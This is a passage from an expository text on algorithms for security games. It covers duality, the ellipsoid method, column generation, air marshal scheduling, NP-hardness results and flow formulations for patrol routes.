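In the game with 100 targets and 10 guards, the input is only 400 payoffs and the number 10, or about 3 kilobytes. The entire 28-petabyte table can be computed from those 401 numbers. An algorithm that starts by writing out the table therefore takes time exponential in the size of the input.

This problem arose in other fields long before security games. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, study the general problem of finding the best member of a finite set that is exponentially large but highly structured. They want a running time polynomial in the number of dimensions, which is n for a security game, so they reject checking every member of the set.

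A short input is of little use if the answer is too long to write down. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to every allocation, so an answer could consist of 1.7 × 10¹³ numbers. But by Carathéodory's theorem, if a point in n-dimensional space is a weighted average of a collection of points, however large, it is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. Here the points are allocations and the weights are probabilities, so n + 1 allocations are enough to produce any implementable coverage vector.

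The proof removes allocations one at a time from any lottery that uses more than n + 1 of them, without changing the coverage of any target. A change in the probabilities keeps every target's coverage and the total probability fixed if it satisfies n + 1 linear equations, one for each target and one for the total. There are more than n + 1 probabilities to change, so some nonzero change satisfies all the equations. The changes add up to zero, so some probabilities must fall. Scaling the change up until one probability reaches zero removes an allocation. Repeating this leaves at most n + 1 allocations.

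Suppose two guards choose evenly among all six pairs of four targets, which gives every target coverage 0.5. The pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} together cover each target once. So do {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and so do {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The defender can therefore move all the probability from the last four pairs to {1, 2} and {3, 4}, choosing evenly between them, without changing any coverage.

The defender needs at most n allocations for an optimal strategy. This follows from counting constraints, and *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) uses an argument of this kind. The linear program for target t has one variable for each allocation but only n constraints besides the requirements p_e ≥ 0. It always has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints define, where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are variables. At most n of those equalities can come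 from constraints other than p_e ≥ 0, so all but at most n of the probabilities must be zero. With 100 targets, the defender can write down an optimal strategy as a list of at most 100 allocations and their probabilities.

The input and output are short, so reading and writing them does not require exponential time. Finding the answer may still be hard, just as finding an assignment that satisfies a 3-SAT formula is NP-hard even though the assignment is short.

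An algorithm can find the best of 10¹³ allocations in a few thousand steps if its running time depends on the logarithm of the number of allocations. Each allocation is a list of n zeros and ones, so E has at most 2ⁿ members, and the base-2 logarithm of its size is at most n. When E is close to that limit, an algorithm that takes n³ steps takes about the cube of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Computer scientists call such a running time polylogarithmic. Looking up a word in a dictionary is fast for a similar reason. Because the words are in order, about 20 comparisons will find one word among a million.

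An algorithm can avoid listing every allocation in E only if E has structure it can use. In the **best-response problem**, each target has a weight, and the defender wants the allocation that protects the largest total weight. If any guard can protect any target, the defender sorts the targets by weight and protects the top k, where k is the number of guards. With 100 targets and 10 guards, sorting 100 numbers finds the best of 1.7 × 10¹³ allocations. An algorithm for the best-response problem is enough to solve a zero-sum game.

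### The defender's program and the attacker's

In a zero-sum game, the defender's problem is a single linear program. It maximises the payoff u that the defender can guarantee whichever target the attacker chooses:

maximise u
subject to x_i · r_i + (1 − x_i) · c_i ≥ u for every target i
x_i = Σ p_e · e_i for every target i
Σ p_e = 1, and p_e ≥ 0 for every e in E.

It has a variable p_e for each allocation, so nobody can write it out for a large game. But every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one constraint for each variable of the original and one variable for each of its constraints. When the original has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and their optimal values are equal. Here the dual is the attacker's problem. Let y_i be the probability that the attacker hits target i:

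minimise Σ c_i · y_i + b
subject to b ≥ Σ w_i · e_i for every allocation e in E
w_i = (r_i − c_i) · y_i for every target i
Σ y_i = 1, and y_i ≥ 0 for every target i.

The sum Σ c_i · y_i is the defender's expected payoff with no guards. The weight w_i is the defender's expected gain from covering target i, which is the probability of an attack there times the difference a guard makes to the payoff. An allocation e gains the total weight of the targets it covers, and b must be at least as large as the gain from every allocation. Since the attacker minimises the whole expression, b equals the largest gain at the optimum. The program therefore finds the attack probabilities that leave the defender worst off when the defender responds optimally.

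In the four-target game from the previous section, the two programs reach the same optimal value. Every r_i in this game is 0, and the table below uses the attack probabilities found in that section.

| Target | c_i | y_i | c_i · y_i | w_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Sum** | | 1.0 | −4.8 | |

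Each target has weight 1.2, so every pair of targets has a total weight of 2.4, and the smallest permissible b is 2.4. The value is −4.8 + 2.4 = −2.4, again an expected loss of 2.4. Any solution to the attacker's program gives an upper limit on the defender's payoff, and any solution to the defender's program gives a payoff the defender can guarantee. When the two values are equal, neither side can do better, and this can be confirmed without checking any other solutions.

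### One best response instead of 10¹³ checks

The attacker's program has few variables, since y determines the weights and b is a single number. But it has a constraint for every allocation, so an algorithm that checks the constraints one by one still takes time exponential in the number of targets.

For any proposed y and b, the algorithm can quickly check the constraints on y alone. It can check all the rest by computing the weights w_i and solving the best-response problem once, which finds the allocation with the largest total weight. If that total is at most b, every other allocation's total is too, so all of these constraints hold. If it is more than b, that allocation's constraint fails.

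Suppose the attacker hits each of the four targets with probability 0.25 and proposes b = 4. The weights are 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75. The best pair to defend is targets 1 and 2, whose weights total 4.5, more than 4, so the proposal violates the constraint for (1, 1, 0, 0). Raising b to 4.5 satisfies every constraint and gives a value of −6.25 + 4.5 = −1.75. The defender loses only 1.75 when the attacker picks evenly, compared with 2.4 under the attacker's best plan.

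Computer scientists call this task **separation**. Given a point and a region, a separation algorithm either confirms that the point lies in the region or produces an inequality that holds for every point in the region but not for the given point.

### What the ellipsoid method guarantees

Most algorithms for linear programs need the full list of constraints, but Khachiyan's ellipsoid method needs only a separation algorithm. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched in some directions. With one unknown, it is an interval, and the method amounts to repeated halving.

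Grötschel and colleagues describe the general procedure, which begins with a ball large enough to contain the whole region. At each step, the method runs the separation algorithm on the centre of the current ellipsoid. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, parallel to that constraint, and discards the half that cannot contain a solution. If the centre satisfies all the constraints, it is a valid solution, and the method discards the half with worse values. The method then encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeats the step.

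Each step shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor that depends only on the number of unknowns. This factor is close to 1 when there are many unknowns, so with 100 of them it takes up to about 280 steps to halve the volume. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows only with the square of the number of unknowns, times a logarithm that reflects the accuracy and the size of the starting ball, and it does not depend on the number of constraints. Because the error shrinks exponentially, the method can get close enough to the exact optimum in polynomial time to find it by rounding.

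If an agency has a polynomial-time algorithm for the best-response problem, it can solve the zero-sum game in time polynomial in n, however many allocations E contains. The converse also holds, as a later section explains.

The steps so far produce an attack plan, but the defender needs a probability distribution over allocations. The allocations that the best-response algorithm returned along the way are enough to build one. There are only polynomially many of them, and the ellipsoid method would have taken exactly the same steps if the attacker's program had contained only their constraints. The defender's program restricted to those allocations therefore has the same optimal value and is small enough to solve directly.

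*Non-additive Security Games* (2016) applies the same combination of a program with few variables, the ellipsoid method and a best-response algorithm to games in which the effect of covering several targets is not the sum of the effects of covering each one.

For general-sum games, the same method works for each of the n programs. The dual of the program for target t has a constraint for every allocation, and finding the allocation with the largest total weight shows whether they all hold. However, the weight on target t can be negative, because extra coverage there may drive the attacker to another target.

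In an example game from Guo and colleagues, one guard either tours targets 1, 2 and 3 or stands at target 4. An optimal solution to the dual of the program for target 2 has a weight of 100 on target 1, −100 on target 2 and zero on the others. The tour and the post at target 4 both have a total weight of zero. The tour would have a total weight of 100 if the guard could skip target 2.

Xu defines the best-response problem only for non-negative weights, and his proof for general-sum games does not deal with the case where target t has a negative weight. The proof works if guards may skip targets, because the algorithm can treat the negative weight as zero and then drop t from the allocation it finds. If guards have to complete their tours, the defender needs a best-response algorithm that also accepts a negative weight, which can be a harder problem.

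### Column generation

The ellipsoid method is of little use for computing schedules. Grötschel and colleagues wrote that their algorithms seemed much slower than special-purpose ones and were not meant to compete with them. They aimed to prove that polynomial algorithms exist for many problems at once. With 3,000 unknowns, about as many as in the largest air marshal game above, their bound on the number of steps is at least 36 million. Each step updates a table of 9 million numbers, and the proof requires the algorithm to keep at least 180 million binary digits of each number. The lecture slides *IE418*, from a course on integer programming, describe the method as computationally impractical but its theoretical consequences as enormous.

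In practice, researchers use the best-response algorithm differently, in a method called **column generation**, which *Security Games with Information Leakage* describes. The method starts with a few allocations and solves the defender's program as if E contained no others. The dual of this small program gives attack probabilities, which determine the weights. The best-response algorithm then searches all of E for the allocation with the largest total weight. If that allocation would improve the defender's payoff against those attack probabilities, the method adds it to the list and repeats. Otherwise, the current solution is optimal for the full game.

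In the four-target game, the procedure can start with just the pair {1, 2}. When several allocations tie for the best response, the run below uses the one with the lowest-numbered targets.

| Round | Allocations in the program | Defender's expected loss | Attack probabilities | Allocation to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | {1, 3} |
| 2 | as before, and {1, 3} | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | {1, 4} |
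| 3 | as before, and {1, 4} | 2.67 | 0, 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 | {2, 3} |
| 4 | as before, and {2, 3} | 2.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | none |

In the first round the guards always leave target 3 open, so the attacker goes there, and the best response covers it. By the fourth round, all the targets have weight 1.2, and no pair does better than the pairs already in the program. The defender plays {1, 2} with probability 0.4 and {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} with probability 0.2 each. This lottery differs from the one in the previous section but gives the same coverage, and the procedure never used {2, 4} or {3, 4}.

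An agency can also stop early and know how far it is, at most, from the optimum. In round 3, the defender can guarantee a loss of at most 2.67. Against that round's attack probabilities, the best of the six pairs leaves an expected loss of 1.33, so no strategy can guarantee less. The optimum therefore lies between 1.33 and 2.67.

Column generation always finishes, because each round adds an allocation not yet in the program and E is finite. But this argument bounds the number of rounds only by the number of allocations. Nothing like the ellipsoid method's volume argument limits the rounds to a polynomial in n. Column generation is closely related to the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the feasible region.

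A recent result makes a general guarantee of that kind less likely. In November 2026, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomial length along the edges connects any two corners of a polytope. Huiberts explains that a simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot be polynomial in the worst case. She adds that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and that versions of the method that slightly perturb the constraints do run in polynomial time. The disproof is no reason to expect column generation to be slow on real patrol schedules, but a guarantee for it will have to use some property specific to security games.

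### Where the measure needs care

An algorithm should count as efficient only if its running time is polynomial in the number of targets n, with an exponent that does not depend on the number of guards k. The number of allocations grows roughly as nᵏ, so if k is always 10, a method that lists every allocation technically runs in polynomial time. It is still impractical, because going from 100 targets to 200 multiplies the list by about 1,300, to 2.2 × 10¹⁶. An agency with two guards and 100 targets can use this method, since it has only 4,950 pairs to list.

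The input also includes the digits of the payoffs. Blocki and colleagues assume K binary digits per payoff, so the input for n targets has a length proportional to n · K. Kalai reported a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means that for a linear program written out in full, the number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. The number of steps still depends on the number of constraints, so the algorithm does not by itself help with a program that has one constraint for every allocation.

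The number of digits in the payoffs matters little in practice. Blocki and colleagues study auditors who also choose how heavily to punish violations, and one of their algorithms is efficient only if the number of digits is fixed. They consider this assumption reasonable because nobody knows the payoffs of such a game precisely enough to need many digits.

How the modeller describes E makes a much larger difference. Grötschel and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a problem depends on how a region is specified and not only on its shape. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, so a list of its faces is much shorter than a list of its corners. The n-dimensional version of an octahedron has 2ⁿ faces and only 2n corners. If a modeller lists every allocation in E, the best-response problem is trivial, since a computer can add up the weights of each allocation in turn. The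 problem becomes hard only when the description is much shorter than E.

Korzhyk describes E by a list of schedules. If a schedule is a pair of flights, 100 flights allow at most 4,950 schedules, and a running time polynomial in the length of the list is good enough. Schedules of five flights allow up to about 75 million, and with no limit on the length of a schedule the list could grow to 2¹⁰⁰ entries. An algorithm could then run in time polynomial in the length of its input and still be too slow to use, because the input would be exponentially long in the number of flights.

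A graph can describe a patrol's possible routes much more briefly than a list can. Suppose a patrol can be at any of 10 positions at each of 20 times, and can move to at most three positions between one time and the next. The graph has 200 points and at most 570 connections, but it can contain more than 11 billion routes. An algorithm that needs a list of routes would be slow here, while one that works directly on the graph might not be.

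The modeller may have no explicit description of E, only a procedure that returns the best allocation for any weights, such as an agency's existing scheduling software. The ellipsoid method and column generation can still run, because they use E only through such a procedure. Their running time then depends on how many times they call it and how long each call takes.

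## Air marshals and specialised units: when coverage probabilities can be carried out

ERASER's two coverage rules are enough only if every guard can protect every target, which is true at few agencies. An air marshal who lives in Chicago cannot begin the day in Miami, and a team trained to search luggage may be useless at a control tower. An agency whose program ignores such limits may be less safe than it thinks.

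Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2010 that the game can be easy to solve or NP-hard, depending on whether the guards differ in what they can protect and how many targets one guard covers at a time.

### Specialised guards at single targets

Suppose each guard still stands at one target, but has a personal list of targets that he or she can protect. The defender now needs a probability x_gi for each guard g and each target i on that guard's list. The program for target t is:

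maximise x_t · r_t + (1 − x_t) · c_t
subject to x_i = Σ_g x_gi ≤ 1 for every target i
Σ_i x_gi ≤ 1 for every guard g
x_i · ζ_i + (1 − x_i) · ρ_i ≤ x_t · ζ_t + (1 − x_t) · ρ_t for every target i
x_gi ≥ 0 for every guard g and every target i on the guard's list.

As before, the defender solves one such program for each target and keeps the best result. With 10 guards and 100 targets, each program has at most 1,000 variables.

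Take a small zero-sum game with three targets, where an attack on an uncovered target costs the defender 15, 10 or 6. Guard A can protect any of the three, and guard B only targets 2 and 3. Making the expected losses equal gives coverage of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and an expected loss of 3 everywhere. These assignment probabilities achieve it:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
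| Guard A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Guard B | not able | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Coverage** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The defender still has to turn the probabilities in the table into daily assignments. If A and B drew their posts independently, both would be at target 2 on 6 per cent of days and at target 3 on 4 per cent. Coverage at target 2 would then be 0.64 instead of 0.7, and the expected loss there would rise from 3 to 3.6. The defender therefore has to draw the two posts together, so that the guards are never assigned the same target.

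The **Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem** guarantees that such a lottery exists. By this theorem, any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to at most 1 is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. Here, each table of zeros and ones is an assignment for one day, in which each guard has at most one post and each post has at most one guard. The weights are the probabilities of drawing each assignment in the lottery.

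The lottery can be found by hand, by taking one assignment at a time out of the table and giving it as much probability as possible:

| Step | Guard A | Guard B | Probability | Left in A's row | Left in B's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target 1 | target 2 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | –, 0.1, 0.4 |
| 2 | target 1 | target 3 | 0.3 | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | –, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 3 | target 2 | target 3 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | –, 0.1, 0 |
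| 4 | target 3 | target 2 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | –, 0, 0 |

The probability in step 1 cannot exceed 0.5, although both of its entries are larger. That assignment leaves target 3 unguarded, and target 3 still needs 0.5 of coverage, so half of the probability must remain for assignments that cover it. Step 2 stops at 0.3 because that is all the coverage A has left at target 1.

The procedure never gets stuck, because a suitable next assignment always exists. Call a row or column full if its remaining total equals the remaining probability. Every later assignment has to use all the full rows and columns. Any k full rows together total k times the remaining probability, and no column total exceeds the remaining probability, so the nonzero entries in those rows lie in at least k columns. By Hall's theorem, each full row can therefore be paired with its own column through a nonzero entry. The same argument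 pairs each full column with its own row, and the two pairings can be merged into one that covers every full row and column. Each step empties an entry or makes another row or column full, so the number of steps is at most the number of entries, rows and columns together.

Kiekintveld and colleagues had already proved in 2009 that such lotteries exist, but they gave no polynomial-time method for finding one. The theorem makes the problem as tractable for specialised guards who each cover a single target as it is for identical guards.

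Blocki and colleagues apply the same theorem to auditors who have the skill or authority to check only some records, such as managers who check only their direct reports. They also describe the implementable coverage vectors without referring to individual assignments. For every group of guards, the total coverage of the targets that only this group can protect must not exceed the number of guards in the group. If the airport above had a fourth target that only guard A could protect, x_1 + x_4 could not exceed 1, but ERASER's rules would allow full coverage of both targets.

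The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of guards, so this description can be long. Blocki and colleagues give conditions under which it is short, and hierarchies of managers meet them. Using this description made some security games more than 100 times faster to solve.

### Air marshals and IRIS

Air marshals are undercover officers who fly on commercial aircraft to deter or stop an attack. According to Kiekintveld and colleagues, US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and over 2,000 international flights a day in 2009, far more than the marshals could cover. A marshal also has to be in the right city at the right time and get home. In an example from *IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, no single marshal can protect both a 10:00 flight from New York to Los Angeles and a 10:30 flight from London to Chicago.

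IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) is a program built for the Federal Air Marshal Service. The service was reviewing it in December 2008 and, according to Jain and colleagues, has used it to a limited extent on international flights since October 2009. The scheduler enters the number of marshals in each home city and the week's flights. IRIS lists the legal tours, which are sequences of flights that bring a marshal back to the starting point. It then computes coverage probabilities with ERASER-C and draws actual schedules from them.

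Entering the payoffs was a practical obstacle. One test covered 2,571 flights in a week, and at four payoffs each the scheduler would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. In IRIS, the scheduler instead enters values of attributes, such as a destination's risk, and the software combines them into payoffs for each flight. This took 114 entries, and that total does not grow with the number of flights.

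In the model, the defender chooses tours but the attacker chooses single flights. Tsai and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which flights A and B have medium value, C has high value and D has low value. A marshal can fly either A and B or C and D. Suppose attacks on A, B, C and D without a marshal aboard would cause losses of 5, 5, 9 and 1 respectively. If the attacker also had to choose a pair, both pairs would be worth 10, and a single marshal would fly each half the time. But the attacker can choose C alone, for an expected loss of 4.5. If the marshal instead flies C and D nine times out of fourteen, the expected loss is about 3.2 whether the attacker chooses A, B or C.

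In simulations with real flight data for one foreign region and invented payoffs, a uniform lottery over tours gave the defender a payoff 19 per cent worse than IRIS did, and a lottery weighted by flight value gave one 9 per cent worse. As with ARMOR's test, the researchers scored all the schedules with the model IRIS had optimised against.

### Pairs of targets and identical guards

When one guard covers a whole schedule, such as the two flights of a round trip, some coverage vectors that look reasonable are impossible. Kiekintveld and colleagues describe a guard who must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. This guard can cover targets 1 and 3 with probability 0.5 each only by always covering target 2.

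With identical guards, the natural program has a variable y_s for the probability that some guard takes schedule s. The coverage of target i is the sum of y_s over the schedules that contain i, and it can be at most 1. The sum of y_s over all schedules can be at most k. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that a guard may skip part of a schedule, so shorter versions of each schedule also count as schedules.

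Any real lottery can be arranged to obey these rules, because a guard can skip a target that is already protected. The program's best value is therefore never worse than what the defender can achieve, but it may be better, in which case the defender cannot achieve it.

When every schedule contains at most two targets, the schedules can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each target and a line for each pair that one guard can cover. For international round trips, each line joins an outbound flight to a return flight, so the probabilities y_s fit into a table with a row for each outbound flight and a column for each return flight. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that this table can be turned into a lottery over sets of tours that do not overlap. Korzhyk's 2013 thesis adds rows and columns for marshals who protect only one flight of a pair.

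If the probabilities add up to 2, the basic theorem can give a schedule with three marshals on some days and one on others, although the service has two every day. Korzhyk uses a stronger version, in which no day needs more than k marshals if the probabilities add up to at most k. This works because overlaying the tours of a busy day and a quiet day produces chains in which the two days' tours alternate. Swapping the tours in a suitable chain between the two days leaves the busy day with one tour fewer and the quiet day with one more, without changing any flight's coverage.

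The theorem does not apply if the picture contains an **odd cycle**, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The smallest is a triangle, which arises when one patrol can cover any two of three buildings around a courtyard. With two such courtyards and three patrols, the program can give each of the six pairs of buildings a probability of 0.5. These probabilities add up to 3, the number of patrols, and each building belongs to two pairs, so its coverage appears to be 1.

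With three patrols and two courtyards, one courtyard gets at most one patrol, so the patrols can actually cover at most five of the six buildings on any day. The best strategy is to choose a courtyard at random, cover it completely with two patrols, and send the third to a random pair of buildings in the other. Each building then has coverage ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅔ = 5/6. If an attack on an open building causes a loss of 6, the program gives an expected loss of 0, but the true optimum is 1.

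### Finding the best pairs

Although this program fails, the case of identical guards with schedules of two targets is still tractable. As the previous section explained, a polynomial algorithm for the best-response problem is enough. Here the problem is to find the k pairs of targets that cover the largest total weight, which Korzhyk and colleagues call a weighted 2-cover problem.

Picking the heaviest pair first does not always maximise the total weight covered. Suppose four targets in a row have weights 3, 4, 4 and 3, and each of two guards can cover two neighbouring targets. The heaviest pair is the middle one, with a weight of 8, and the second guard can then add only 3, for a total of 11. Placing one guard on the first two targets and the other on the last two covers all four, for a total of 14.

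Standard algorithms solve the problem in polynomial time once it is written as a **matching** problem, which means choosing lines that share no dots and have the greatest total weight. Each dot is a target, and each line joins two targets that one guard can cover. A line's weight is the sum of the weights at its ends. If two guards would cover the same target, one can skip it without loss, so each target needs to be counted only once. A guard who covers a single target is represented by a line from that target to its own extra dot, which has weight zero.

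The matching must also use exactly k lines. One way to ensure this is to add 2n − 2k spare dots to the original 2n, joining each spare dot to every original dot by a line of weight zero. The algorithm then looks for the best matching that includes every dot. Each spare dot pairs with an original dot, so the remaining 2k original dots must pair among themselves, in k lines.

In general-sum games, the attacked target t can have a negative weight. If marshals have to fly both legs, the algorithm then runs twice. The first run leaves out every schedule that contains t. The second run keeps those schedules, counts t as zero, and adds its negative weight to the total afterwards. The larger result is the optimum, because an allocation either covers t or does not.

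### Marshals from different cities

Kiekintveld and colleagues knew in 2009 that ERASER-C could return coverage probabilities that cannot be carried out. They therefore limited it to schedules of two flights without odd cycles, and wrote that the program would need additional constraints if odd cycles were possible. This limit is enough when all marshals are identical, as the outbound and return table shows, but not when there are several types of marshal, each with its own list of tours, which ERASER-C also allows.

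Korzhyk and colleagues show this with four targets, the outbound flights O1 and O2 and the return flights R1 and R2. One marshal can fly O1 with R1, or O2 with R2. The other can fly O1 with R2, or O2 with R1. The tours form no odd cycles. The program gives each of the four tours a probability of 0.5, so each marshal's probabilities add up to 1 and every flight appears to have coverage 1.

| First marshal | Second marshal | Flight left open |
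|---|---|---|
| O1 and R1 | O1 and R2 | O2 |
| O1 and R1 | O2 and R1 | R2 |
| O2 and R2 | O1 and R2 | R1 |
| O2 and R2 | O2 and R1 | O1 |

The two marshals' tours always share a flight, so one of the four flights is left uncovered. The defender can cover each flight with probability 0.75 by playing the four rows equally often, and no other strategy guarantees more.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kiekintveld and colleagues report that simple heuristics, applied to realistic data, produced schedules whose coverage came close to the computed probabilities. The error is also limited when each marshal draws a tour independently from his or her own probabilities. If these add up to x for some flight, the chance that no marshal is aboard is at most e⁻ˣ. The flight's true coverage is therefore at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is never less than about 63 per cent of x. In the four-flight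 example, independent draws give a coverage of 0.75, so an agency that relies on the program may still believe that a flight is always guarded when it is unguarded one time in four.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when guards differ, even if schedules contain two targets, there are no odd cycles and the game is zero-sum. A polynomial-time method is therefore unlikely to close the gap. Korzhyk's thesis gives the full proof, which translates a logical formula into a security game in which the defender can protect every target only if the formula can be satisfied.

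For each variable p, the game has a ring of 2C targets, where each pair of neighbours is a schedule. If the pairs are numbered around the ring, the C guards labelled "p" can take the even pairs and the C guards labelled "not p" can take the odd ones. The game also has a separate pair of targets for each clause, open only to guards whose label appears in that clause, and C · (V − 1) spare pairs that any guard can take.

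This makes 4CV targets and 2CV guards. Each guard covers two targets, so the guards can protect every target only if no two of them overlap. A ring of even length can be covered without overlap in just two ways, by all its even pairs or by all its odd pairs. So either all the "p" guards or all the "not p" guards are busy on the ring, and the others are free. The variable p counts as true if the "p" guards are free and as false if the "not p" guards are free. The free guards can protect a clause's pair only if one of them has a label that appears in the clause, which means that the clause is true. An allocation that protects every target therefore gives an assignment that satisfies the formula, and the same steps in reverse turn a satisfying assignment into such an allocation.

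The formula "(p or q) and (not p or q)" has two variables and two clauses, and gives 16 targets and 8 guards. It is true when q is true and p is false. The two "p" guards then cover p's ring, and the two "not q" guards cover q's ring. The two "q" guards cover the clause pairs, and the two "not p" guards cover the two spare pairs.

In the last step of the proof, the defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an uncovered target and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is 0 if some allocation covers every target and negative otherwise. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would therefore decide whether any given formula can be satisfied.

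### Tours of three flights

When schedules contain three targets, the problem is hard even for identical guards. The compact program also fails there. The caption to Korzhyk and colleagues' example counts six triples with a probability of 0.5 each, which would take three guards and not the two it mentions. Four triples on six targets make the numbers fit:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 6}.

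With two guards, the program can give each triple a probability of 0.5. Each target belongs to two triples, so its coverage appears to be 1. But any two triples share exactly one target, so two guards can cover at most five of the six targets. Each of the six pairs of triples leaves a different target uncovered, so choosing a pair uniformly at random covers every target with probability 5/6, which is the best possible.

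The hardness proof starts from **exact 3-cover**, which is NP-hard. Given 3q elements and a list of triples of those elements, the problem is to decide whether some q of the triples together contain every element exactly once. In the corresponding security game, each element is a target, each triple is a schedule, and the defender has q identical guards. An attack on an uncovered target gives the defender −1 and the attacker 1, and an attack on a covered target gives both of them 0.

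If an exact cover exists, the defender can use it every day and lose nothing. Conversely, if the defender's expected loss is 0, every target has coverage 1, so every allocation in the lottery covers all 3q targets. Because q guards can cover at most 3q targets, their triples cannot overlap and so form an exact cover. The four triples above contain no exact cover, and the defender's expected loss is 1/6. Adding {4, 5, 6} gives the exact cover {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, and the loss falls to 0.

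Approximating the value of the game to within less than 1/(2n) is also hard. If an exact cover exists, the value is 0. Otherwise, every allocation leaves at least one target open, so some target is open with probability at least 1/n and the defender loses at least 1/n. An algorithm with an error below 1/(2n) could distinguish these two cases and therefore solve exact 3-cover.

### Easy and hard cases

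The table summarises the results of Korzhyk and colleagues. "Polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm finds an optimal Stackelberg strategy. All the hard cases remain hard even for zero-sum games.

| | One target per guard | Pairs, no odd cycles | Any pairs | Three or more targets per guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical guards** | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
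| **Guards who differ** | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Using a different kind of equilibrium does not avoid the hard cases. The hardness proofs use zero-sum games, where all three kinds give the defender the same optimal strategies, so a fast algorithm for finding the defender's Nash strategy would also solve exact 3-cover.

The Los Angeles checkpoints and canine teams belong in the easiest cell, but air marshals do not. Marshals with different home cities are in the hard row even if they only fly out and back, and domestic tours with connections would put even identical marshals in the last column. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* reports that earlier algorithms either failed to scale on large problems with arbitrary schedules or gave incorrect solutions.

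The table describes the hardest games in each class, so a particular agency's game may be much easier. For instance, the exact 3-cover proof assumes that the number of guards grows with the number of targets, but an agency with only two guards can list every allocation.

The shape of the schedules also matters. *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities* (Letchford and Conitzer, 2013) studies guards who watch the points of a network, and finds both hard cases and cases where the compact approach works. Clanin and Bhattacharya's list of tractable cases includes some games whose schedules are paths along a line or through a tree-like network, and these paths can be long.

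The problem can be easy to solve even when schedules are long, as a metro line shows. Suppose identical patrols each cover a stretch of neighbouring stations and may skip stations at either end. For given station weights, let f(i, j) be the largest weight that j patrols can cover among the first i stations. This is the larger of two values. If station i is left uncovered, the value is f(i − 1, j). Otherwise, the last patrol covers a stretch ending at i, and the value is the most that this stretch and the other j − 1 patrols on the stations before it can cover. Filling in a table of f from left to right takes polynomial time, even if each patrol covers 10 stations. This works because stretches of a single line overlap only with their neighbours, whereas the triples in the hardness proof could overlap in any pattern.

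## Patrol boats and trains: guards who move through space and time

The metro patrols each hold one stretch of stations all day, but most real patrols move, and a boat at one end of a harbour at nine o'clock cannot be at the other end a minute later. To fit moving patrols into a security game, the modeller divides the area into places and the day into time points, and treats each pair of a place and a time as a target. These pairs form a grid. The attacker picks one pair, such as the north pier at 10:20, and does not travel through the grid (attackers who choose routes come later). A boat covers one place at each time point, so its route is a path through the grid.

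Suppose three places lie in a row and a boat can move at most one place between time points. There are then seven possible moves at each step, three from the middle and two from each end. With ten time points, there are 63 moves and 30 targets, one for each place at each time. The number of routes is 3 with one time point, 7 with two, 17 with three, 41 with four and 8,119 with ten. Two identical boats can take about 33 million pairs of routes.

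### The best response as a flow

In the best-response problem, each of the 30 points has a weight, and the defender wants the k routes that together cover the most weight. With one boat, this is easy to solve by working forward in time. At each point, the defender adds that point's weight to the weight of the heaviest route ending at any point the boat could have come from.

Planning for two boats is harder because a point that both visit counts only once. The weights below, for three places and three time points, show the problem.

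| Place | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The heaviest single route is A, B, C, with a weight of 13. A method that plans each boat separately sends both boats along it and counts 26, although together they cover only 13. With better routes, the two boats can cover all 19.

Xu points out that such problems can be written as a **minimum-cost flow**, the cheapest way to send a given number of units through a network of one-way edges. Each edge has a cost per unit and a capacity, which is the most it can carry. The construction comes from Xu, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *Solving Zero-Sum Security Games in Discretized Spatio-Temporal Domains*:

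1. Draw two dots for each point of the grid, "in" and "out". Join them with an edge of capacity 1 whose cost is minus the point's weight.
2. For every move a boat can make, draw an edge of cost zero from the "out" dot of the earlier point to the "in" dot of the later one.
3. Add a start dot with edges to all the "in" dots at the first time point, and an end dot with edges from all the "out" dots at the last.
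4. Send k units from start to end at the lowest total cost.

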